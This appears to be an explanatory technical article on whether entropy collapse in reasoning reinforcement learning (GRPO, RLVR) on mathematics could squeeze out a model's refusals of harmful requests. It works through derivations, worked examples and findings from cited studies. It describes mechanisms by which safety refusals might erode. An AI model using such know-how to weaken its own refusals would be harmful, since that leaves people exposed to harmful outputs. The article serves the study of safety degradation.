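# Entropy collapse in reasoning RL and the refusal of harmful requests

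## What is the claim about entropy and refusal?

Reasoning RL is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers also call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made it prominent. As training goes on, the model's outputs tend to become much less varied, a side effect called entropy collapse.

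Developers also train language models, at an earlier stage, to refuse some requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. According to one hypothesis, entropy collapse eliminates responses that a model gives infrequently, and refusals are among them. If so, training on mathematics could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though that training contained none.

### A training step on one problem

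Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning RL, begins by sampling a group of responses, called rollouts, from the model. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses groups of eight. For example, the prompt might be "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40?", whose answer is 820. If two of the eight rollouts end in 820, a checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout with muddled working and the right number still gets 1.

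GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage: +0.75 for the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Bottman and Oblomkov stop there. The standard version, which Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, set out, also divides by the spread of the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

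The standard deviation in this group is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct rollouts more probable where they occurred, and the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule keeps the change small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction of its advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

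Training repeats this over many problems. For example, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, drew on DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems from mathematics competitions and similar sources. These problems don't include harmful requests, like one for a phishing email, so the model never samples a refusal of a harmful request during training, and training never rewards or penalizes one. Some developers add safety rewards, but the hypothesis concerns training without them.

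### Policy entropy

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It builds a response token by token, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how uncertain that choice is. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, define it in the usual way:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

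Here, s is the prompt together with the text so far, π(a | s) is the probability of the next token a, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four terms in the entropy sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the model nearly always writes the same token next, and the entropy is only 0.17 nats.

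Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the tokens of many rollouts, usually on the training prompts. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of that average to a low level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a collapsed policy as one that puts most of its probability on a limited subset of tokens, and reports that more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Hao and colleagues add that entropy estimated on training prompts carries over well to unseen data such as test sets. But their benchmarks cover math and coding, so this finding is little evidence about entropy on a request for a weapon.

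### Refusal as a response mode

Entropy is measured over tokens, but the hypothesis is about what a response does. A response mode is a class of responses that do the same thing, however they are worded. The two modes that matter on a harmful prompt are refusing and complying. The refusal share is the probability that the model refuses a given prompt. The fraction of refusals among many sampled responses to that prompt estimates this share, so 30 refusals in 100 samples give a share of about 0.3. A minority mode is one with less than half of the probability on a given prompt.

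The hypothesis depends on how likely a model is to refuse each prompt, but safety benchmarks usually report only an average over many prompts. A model with a 90% refusal rate might refuse every prompt nine times in ten, or it might always refuse nine prompts in ten and never refuse the tenth. Neither model has a prompt on which refusal is a minority mode with some probability left to lose, so a squeeze on minority modes could not lower either model's refusal rate.

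Refusal also differs from abstention, which is declining to answer because the question is unanswerable or the model doesn't know the answer. The literature often calls both "refusal", but the distinction matters here because the reward in reasoning RL acts directly on abstention. Shi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on mathematics can cut abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. On an answerable problem, their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov give the general comparison for GRPO. If "I don't know" receives reward b, and an answer has probability p of being correct and receiving reward r, then to a first approximation the update favours abstention only when b is greater than pr, which never happens when b is zero.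 This explanation doesn't require entropy, and it doesn't apply to refusals that training never samples.

Shi and colleagues reversed the result of standard training by changing the reward. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. One 7-billion-parameter model then abstained on 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after standard training.

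### The hypothesis in four steps

For entropy collapse to squeeze out refusals of harmful requests, four things must all be true:

1. Policy entropy falls during reasoning RL.
2. The fall takes probability away from minority modes.
3. Refusal is a minority mode on the harmful prompts in question.
4. The effect reaches prompts that were absent from training.

A drop in entropy does not necessarily mean that a model has lost its minority modes. For example, a model that used to refuse with six different apologies and now always uses the same one has lower entropy but still refuses every request it refused before. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) similarly points out that, in mathematics, overall entropy may drop because a model makes fewer errors, uses less redundant wording or loses valuable ways of solving a problem, and that the overall figure does not show which of these happened.

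The requirement that refusal be a minority mode narrows the claim, because refusals are rare among everything a model writes but common among its responses to harmful prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from two safety-trained models to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most frequent five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the responses to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the responses to harmful ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". These are counts across prompts and do not give the refusal share on any one of them, but they suggest that refusal is the majority response on many openly harmful prompts. On those prompts, a process that makes likely responses likelier would strengthen refusal. The hypothesis is most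 likely to hold for other prompts, perhaps borderline requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

An update on a training prompt can change the response to a prompt outside training, because all prompts share the same parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov use a first-order approximation in which the size and direction of the change depend on how closely the gradients of the two prompts align. A gradient here is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-odds of one verdict over another. The gradients for a problem about sums and a request for malware might align strongly, weakly or not at all, and the approximation alone does not determine which.

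Two other expectations compete with the hypothesis. One is that refusals change because training moves the model away from its reference model (the model before reasoning RL), regardless of what happens to entropy. The other is that refusals hardly change, because a reward for correct mathematics has nothing to do with them. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study of safety under RLVR, gives some support to both. It derives theoretical upper bounds on safety drift when training limits the model's distance from the reference model, and proves conditions under which safety does not degrade.

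A useful test would be a training run that keeps entropy high but still moves the model far from its reference model. Refusals should survive this run if entropy collapse removes them, but they should still disappear if the cause is drift from the reference model.

### Where the idea has been voiced

The closest thing to a published statement of the hypothesis is about abstention. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, observes that "refusal rates often collapse" after reasoning RL, where refusal means not attempting a question. One hypothesis it offers is that sparse rewards and "entropy pressure" together push a model towards definite answers on weak evidence.

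Their own figures, from tests on factual questions, give little support to the entropy part of this hypothesis. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unattempted and DeepSeek-R1, which had large-scale reinforcement learning, left 81, which fits the hypothesis. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unattempted, a version fine-tuned on R1's outputs by ordinary supervised learning left 76, and a model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. The corresponding numbers at the 14-billion-parameter scale were 1,136, 102 and 103. Nearly all of the drop appeared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned models may have copied a habit that reinforcement learning first produced in R1, but the comparison reports only abstention, accuracy and calibration, not entropy.

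Tu and colleagues cite Li and Ng for the hypothesis, but the paper is an awkward fit. Li and Ng are explaining hallucination (false or fabricated statements), and in one theorem they attribute it to entropy that stays *high*. They argue that a model that seldom finds a correct answer must keep sampling widely to find one, and that wide sampling raises the risk of made-up answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reads them this way. Li and Ng's proof concerns what successful exploration would require, not what GRPO does in practice, and reports of entropy collapse indicate that training often fails to keep entropy high.

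Another of their theorems comes closer to what Tu and colleagues describe. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time earns zero reward on every rollout, so the update is also zero and the model stays confidently wrong. This low-entropy trap occurs on training prompts with checkable answers, whereas a harmful request outside any training set has no such answer. Tu and colleagues do not explain whether their "entropy pressure" raises or lowers entropy. A reader could take it either way, since they list entropy regularization, a term that rewards variety, among the usual ingredients of RLVR.

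When they discuss safety in the same position paper, Tu and colleagues instead attribute reasoning models' greater exposure to jailbreaks and privacy leaks to the models' long written reasoning, which gives an attacker more to work with. They do not use entropy in this part of the argument.

No one appears to have published this hypothesis about harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim when they call stock refusals "outlier modes", narrow patterns that a model learns quickly and that later training easily overwrites. But their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and they attribute the fragility to how developers wrote the refusals, not to a fall in entropy during reasoning RL.

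*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) makes an argument that points the opposite way, about training that includes harmful prompts and rewards safe responses. If safe responses to a prompt are so rare that every rollout in the group is unsafe, all the advantages are zero, and only a penalty on distance from the reference model limits the effect of any entropy term in the objective. The entropy term then spreads probability mainly over different unsafe responses. On this argument, keeping entropy up does not by itself make refusal more likely when the model almost never refuses.

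## Why does entropy fall during reasoning RL?

Entropy falls mainly because correct responses tend to consist of tokens to which the model already gave high probability, and training makes those tokens even more likely. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the fall in 11 base models, which had been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training used mathematics and coding problems, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty (which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model).

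In all of these experiments, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. In runs of 2,400 updates, an average of 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 updates and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy improved on almost the same schedule, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 updates and 93% in the first 800.

### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues found that one curve describes the relation between the two:

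R = −a exp(H) + b

Here, R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing among, accuracy under this relation rises linearly as that number shrinks. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be about 0.25 at an entropy of 0.8 nats, 0.40 at 0.4 nats and 0.50 at zero. The value at zero, b − a, is a ceiling because entropy can't fall any further.

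The curve fitted the mathematics and coding runs closely, with only two constants for more than 200 data points. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in coding. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a more direct test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which keeping entropy high did not lower accuracy. With an adjustable entropy bonus that held entropy near its starting value, the model finished at 0.31 nats and averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks.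 With ordinary GRPO, it finished at 0.018 nats and averaged 45.0%.

This doesn't contradict the original fits, which cover training without such a bonus. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because studies with other starting models or with data from a different policy found other patterns.

### The covariance result

The explanation for the fall begins with how a language model produces probabilities. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

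π(a) = exp(z_a) ÷ Σ exp(z_b)

Here, z_a is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens. Cui and colleagues adapt a derivation by Jiacai Liu to find how much entropy changes when an update moves each logit by a small amount Δz_a. *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation step by step.

For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately the sum, over all tokens, of each logit's change times the sensitivity of entropy to that logit. Differentiating the entropy formula gives this sensitivity:

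∂H/∂z_a = −π(a) [ln π(a) + H]

The sum is therefore:

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) [ln π(a) + H] Δz_a

Entropy is minus the average log-probability, so the bracket is the token's log-probability minus the average. Multiplying each token's deviation from an average by another quantity, and then averaging the products, gives a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz_a)

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that tokens with above-average log-probability tend to get larger increases in their logits.

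It remains to say how training moves the logits. Under an algorithm called natural policy gradient, each logit moves by the step size η times the token's advantage A(a), which gives:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

Ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to GRPO, moves each logit by η π(a) A(a) because the model samples likely tokens more often, so the covariance is between ln π(a) and π(a) A(a).

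Rewarding a likely token makes the distribution more lopsided because it takes probability from alternatives that had little to begin with, whereas rewarding an unlikely token makes the distribution more even because it takes probability mostly from the favourite. The threshold between likely and unlikely is exp(−H), as the bracket in the derivation shows. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below.

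### A three-token example

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens, A, B and C, and only one leads to a correct answer. The advantages here are relative to the model's expected reward.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Advantage if only A is correct | Advantage if only C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.357 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

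The entropy is 0.802 nats, which puts the dividing line at a probability of about 0.45. Only A is above it. The advantages in each column average to zero under the model's probabilities, so the covariance is just the average of log-probability times advantage. If A is correct, this is:

0.7 × (−0.357) × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.609) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−2.303) × (−0.7) ≈ 0.31

With a step size of 0.1 and the natural policy gradient, the predicted change in entropy is −0.031 nats. Recomputing the probabilities exactly gives a change of −0.032 nats. The probability of token A rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and that of token C falls from 0.10 to 0.093.

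If C is correct, the covariance is −0.15 and entropy rises by about 0.015 nats. The policy's most likely choice was wrong, and the update moves some probability away from it. Ordinary policy gradient gives smaller changes in both cases, with the same signs.

So entropy falls when a model learns mostly that the choices it already favoured were right, but learning doesn't have to lower it. Cui and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch of rollouts and treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was largest early on, when entropy was falling fastest. It was also larger on problems the model usually solved than on problems it usually failed, where its confidence was a poorer guide to correctness.

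Random rewards are a useful comparison because they remove the link between a token's likelihood and its advantage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives that, with random rewards, the expected entropy change has no first-order term and is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is tiny because the step size is tiny.

The derivation assumes that each context has its own logits, so the formula alone predicts no change on a harmful prompt that training never includes. A real model, however, shares its parameters across contexts.

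### Corrections to the estimate

Later work supports the direction of this account, but not the claim that the covariance accurately predicts changes in entropy. Hao and colleagues object that Cui and colleagues assume entropy is uniform across the queries in a batch, which is seldom true in practice.

The assumption matters because the dividing line between likely and unlikely tokens depends on the context. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.75 nats and the dividing line is about 0.17, so rewarding the first token lowers entropy. But the token-level measure that Cui and colleagues use to find influential tokens compares each log-probability with the average over the whole batch. If entropy averages 0.3 nats over the batch, the line moves to about 0.74. The first token then counts as unlikely, so the measure has the wrong sign.

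Hao and colleagues derive a formula that uses the entropy H(s) of each context s. The direction of a token's effect depends on its advantage multiplied by:

δ = −π(1 − π) [ln π + H(s)]

They compared both estimates with the measured entropy changes during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The covariance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 with the measured changes, while theirs had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72.

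*Revisiting Entropy* also finds only weak correlations between covariance and measured entropy change, but explains them differently. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the formula from Hao and colleagues doesn't model AdamW either and still does much better.

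### Why rewarded tokens dominate

Combining the sign of the advantage with the likelihood of the token gives four cases, which Hao and colleagues lay out as quadrants:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response (positive advantage) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Wrong response (negative advantage) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add up these effects over all the tokens in each update and call the total entropy flow. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy flow was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. Entropy flow then approached zero too. This confirms that the estimated token effects add up to the observed collapse,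 but it leaves open why the entropy-lowering updates outweigh the others.

Sampling explains much of the fall. A model samples likely tokens far more often than unlikely ones, so most updates fall in the left-hand column of the table, where correct responses push entropy down and wrong responses push it up. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so these effects might roughly cancel if correct and wrong responses contained equally likely tokens. But *Revisiting Entropy* finds that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones even before training, so the downward push tends to be stronger.

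The same paper separates the two forces by experiment. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy started at 0.366 nats, on the same DAPO problems in three ways:

- With all tokens, entropy ended at 0.018 nats.
- With only the tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, it ended at 0.015.
- With only the tokens whose advantage was zero or negative, it ended at 0.884, more than twice the starting value.

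Hao and colleagues ran a similar comparison and also found that training on correct responses alone collapsed entropy quickly, while training on wrong responses alone kept it high. This is good evidence that positive-advantage tokens drive the collapse in these models. It doesn't show how much of the collapse they cause, because 0.018 and 0.015 are both too close to zero to leave much room for a difference.

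*Revisiting Entropy* repeated its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found an unexpected result. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages should make the sampled responses less likely, but the average probabilities that the model gave to its responses went up, for both correct and wrong responses. The paper still concludes that its overall findings carry over to Llama.

A small number of tokens may account for much of the fall in entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 5.65 among the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports a similar concentration over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend on the disputed covariance measure, but an intervention in *Revisiting Entropy* suggests that the measure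 finds influential tokens. Blocking the updates of a small set of high-covariance tokens left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy of 0.209 nats, compared with 0.058 when the same proportion of tokens was chosen at random from those with positive advantages.

### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

GRPO's clipping rule also affects entropy. It usually limits a token's probability to within 20% of what it was when the model sampled the rollout.

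The limits are symmetric as ratios, but the upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a correct response reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Hao and colleagues counted the clipped tokens in the first ten steps of GRPO and found that most had low probabilities. The upper limit thus removes many of the updates that would raise entropy by reinforcing unlikely tokens in correct responses.

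The lower limit instead protects some of the model's variety, because it stops an unlikely token in a wrong response from losing more than a fifth of its probability in one round. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) proves that, when rewards are random, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it, and reports experiments that show the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to be ones that would have raised entropy, while tokens clipped at the lower limit tended to be ones that would have lowered it.

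*Revisiting Entropy* varied the limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Clipping limits | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 up, 0.2 down (standard, four updates per batch) | 0.018 |
| 0.28 up, 0.2 down | 0.539 |
| 0.2 up, 0.28 down | 0.016 |
| 0.2 up, 0.12 down | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

A modest increase in the upper clipping limit made entropy rise instead of collapse. But clipping can't be the root cause, because entropy still fell by more than 80% without it.

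Experiments with a single update per batch lead to the same conclusion. In this setup, GRPO updates the same model that sampled the rollouts, so no token's probability has changed and nothing is clipped. Entropy still fell, to 0.118 nats in *Revisiting Entropy* and almost to zero in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who used a learning rate nearly three times as high and much smaller batches. Either difference might explain why their model lost more entropy.

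### When entropy holds up or rises

Entropy collapse is common under standard settings, but it is worse with more updates per batch or less varied training data. In *Revisiting Entropy*, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. It was also 0.118 nats after training on the full set of about 17,000 problems, compared with between 0.024 and 0.029 after training on two subsets of 616 problems. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed similar with one subset and fell by about three percentage points with the other.

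A KL penalty can keep entropy stable too, although Cui and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy. A higher upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus can both prevent the collapse, but they can also raise entropy too far. With the upper limit at 0.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates per batch.

The size of the entropy bonus is especially hard to set. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it grow out of control, which they call an "entropy explosion". In *Revisiting Entropy*, a coefficient of 0.001 softened the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. A safe value in one set-up can therefore be too high in another. Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to the bonus being separate from the reward for correct answers. The bonus favours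 a wider spread of tokens whether or not the additional tokens are any good, and it can outweigh the reward.

Most of these measurements come from models without instruction tuning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which developers have not trained to refuse. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which *Revisiting Entropy* trained on the same mathematics problems. Its entropy fell further with more updates per batch.

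## When does falling entropy make a rare response rarer?

A fall in entropy makes a rare response rarer only if it shifts the model's choice between response modes towards the mode that was already more likely. The usual entropy curve is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show whether that choice has shifted or in which direction.

### Mode and wording

Let Y be a complete response and M its mode. The response determines the mode, so the chain rule for entropy splits the uncertainty exactly in two:

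H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y | M)

H(M) is the uncertainty over whether the model refuses or complies, and H(Y | M) is the remaining uncertainty over wording once that mode is known.

With only two modes, H(M) can't exceed 0.69 nats, reached when both are equally likely, but the entropy from wording has no such limit. The entropy of a complete response is the expected sum of the entropies at each token, so a response of 200 tokens at 0.3 nats each has an entropy of 60 nats. If 30% of responses are refusals, H(M) accounts for 0.61 of those nats and wording for the other 59.4.

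Entropy can therefore fall by two thirds while the model refuses just as often. If the average drops from 0.3 to 0.1 nats per token, the total drops from 60 to 20, and the refusal share can still be 0.3. If the model instead stops refusing altogether and the uncertainty over wording stays the same, the total falls by 0.61 nats, or 0.003 nats per token, which would hardly show on a graph of entropy during training.

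Losing refusals can even raise entropy, because refusals are often short and formulaic. Suppose the wording of a refusal has 4 nats of entropy and the wording of a compliant response has 60. If the model refuses 30% of the time, the total entropy is 0.61 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 60, or about 44 nats, where 0.61 is the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying. If the refusals disappear, the total rises to 60.

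It also matters where in the response the model chooses between refusing and complying. If a model always opens a refusal with "Sorry" and a compliant response with "Sure", all of H(M) is in the first token, and averaging over 200 tokens divides it by 200. Entropy at the start of a response would therefore be a better guide to refusals than the average, and sampling responses repeatedly to measure the share that are refusals would be better still.

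### Errors, strategies and phrasing

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* makes a similar split for mathematics problems, according to whether the response is correct. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then:

H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | correct) + (1 − p) H(Y | wrong)

Here, H(R) is the uncertainty over whether the answer will be correct. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 40 nats and wrong ones 80. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, total entropy falls from 60.7 to 44.3 nats, even though the correct responses are as varied as before. Entropy could fall by the same amount if the model made just as many errors but lost some of its ways of solving the problem.

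For correct responses with valid reasoning, the paper separates which strategy a response uses from how it words that strategy. It then takes the exponential of the entropy over strategies to get an effective number of strategies. Three equally likely strategies count as 3, while a 90–10 split between two counts as 1.4.

The experiments used six reinforcement learning algorithms to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all 12 trained models, wrong responses had a higher average token entropy than correct ones. This was also true among only the questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, although two of the 12 differences could have been due to chance. Replacing wrong responses with correct ones would therefore lower average token entropy even if nothing else changed.

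The loss of strategies was much smaller than the loss of entropy. The trained models kept between 84% and almost 100% of their effective number of strategies. An algorithm called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the smaller model kept 84% of its strategies and the larger one 86%. These were still the biggest losses at each size, and they may have hurt performance. The share of MATH500 benchmark problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one.

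The percentages could understate the loss. If a problem starts with an effective number of 1.2 strategies, a model that ends up always using the same one has still kept 83% of that number. The study also ran each algorithm only once per model size and relied on a language model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

Even an accurate forecast of entropy would not show which mode loses probability. In the same study, the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. That match is far closer than Hao and colleagues found for the covariance estimate they tested, probably because the study used measured changes in the logits. But the formula applies to tokens, and a token that becomes more likely may be part of a strategy, a turn of phrase or a formatting habit.

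### What sharpening does to a refusal share

A simple way to model a collapse that does affect the modes is to raise every probability to a power a greater than 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1. With two modes, a refusal share of p becomes:

p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

| Refusal share before | After sharpening, a = 2 | After sharpening, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | less than 0.0001 |
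| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | more than 0.9999 |

Sharpening nearly eliminates refusals on prompts where they were rare and makes them almost certain on prompts where they were common. An average over prompts can hide both changes. If the refusal share is 0.7 on half of a benchmark's prompts and 0.3 on the other half, the average is 0.5 both before and after sharpening.

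The formula assumes that sharpening acts on modes. If it acts on complete responses instead, the result also depends on how each mode's probability is divided among different wordings. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 0.3, using three stock sentences with a probability of 0.1 each, and complies in 70 different ways with a probability of 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities gives the refusals a total weight of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and the compliant responses a total weight of 70 × 0.0001 = 0.007. After rescaling, the refusal share rises from 0.3 to 0.81, because each stock refusal was ten times as likely as any single compliant response.

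This could matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions opened with the same few words. Stock phrasing might protect refusals from a collapse that favours the most likely wording. The effect would depend on the opening tokens, because a model writes one token at a time. If compliant responses begin in many different ways and refusals nearly always begin with "I", sharpening the first-token distribution favours refusal even when refusals make up less than half of responses. If refusals and compliant responses each have only one opening token, the two-mode formula applies.

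### How a fully rewarded minority can shrink

Reinforcement learning does more than raise probabilities to a power, because rewards also affect which responses become more likely. But it can still make a less common kind of response rarer, even if that kind always earns the full reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. Ordinary policy gradient changes the logit of outcome i at a rate of:

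p_i (r_i − average reward)

Here, p_i is the outcome's probability and r_i is its reward. This is the token rule from the covariance derivation, applied to whole outcomes. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the logit of the more likely one therefore increases more, and the ratio of their probabilities widens.

Suppose a model solves an equation correctly by algebra with probability 0.6, correctly by trial and error with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.3. The average reward is 0.7.

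| Mode | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.6 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Trial and error | 0.1 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

Trial and error becomes less likely even though its logit rises. Under the softmax function, a mode gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across modes. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.048, and the logit for trial and error rises by only 0.03.

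Trial and error becomes rarer as training continues. If many small updates follow the same rule until wrong answers fall to 1%, algebra reaches about 96% and trial and error falls to about 3%. The collapse slows down in this example because the advantages shrink as errors disappear, and a real training run would probably stop while some trial and error remained. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, describe complete collapse as inevitable.

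The outcome also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient uses the advantage alone, so both correct modes would get +0.3 and keep their ratio of six to one. Trial and error would then rise towards 14% as the errors disappeared.

Sampling in small groups adds to the problem. A mode with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight rollouts, compared with 22% at a probability of 0.03 and 8% at 0.01. Training can't reinforce a mode that doesn't appear, while other modes can still gain probability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives this as a reason why small early differences compound.

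Sinha and colleagues tested their account in a simple grid game with four equally rewarded regions. The model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus that rewarded varied choices. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes, the model covered all four regions.

This mechanism needs rewards that favour some outcomes over others, so it can't act directly on refusals of harmful requests, which training never samples.

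### What the KL-penalised optimum keeps

A KL penalty gives a different result, at least in theory. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to the problem of maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here, π_ref(y) is the probability of response y under the reference model, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

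Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, because both are multiplied by the same factor. In the equation example, a β of 0.1 gives algebra a probability of 0.857, trial and error 0.143 and wrong answers about 0.00002. Entropy falls because the wrong answers almost disappear, and trial and error, the rare correct method, becomes more common than it was in the reference model.

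If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the optimum under a penalty for departing from the reference model is the reference model. Reasoning RL gives no reward for any response to a harmful request, but this doesn't necessarily protect refusals. Developers compute the penalty on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other prompts.

Rewards that differ even slightly can change the outcome. For any two responses:

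ln(π*(y₁) ÷ π*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁) ÷ π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) ÷ β

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^100, or more than 10^43, so the correct solution to the training problem is near-complete collapse.

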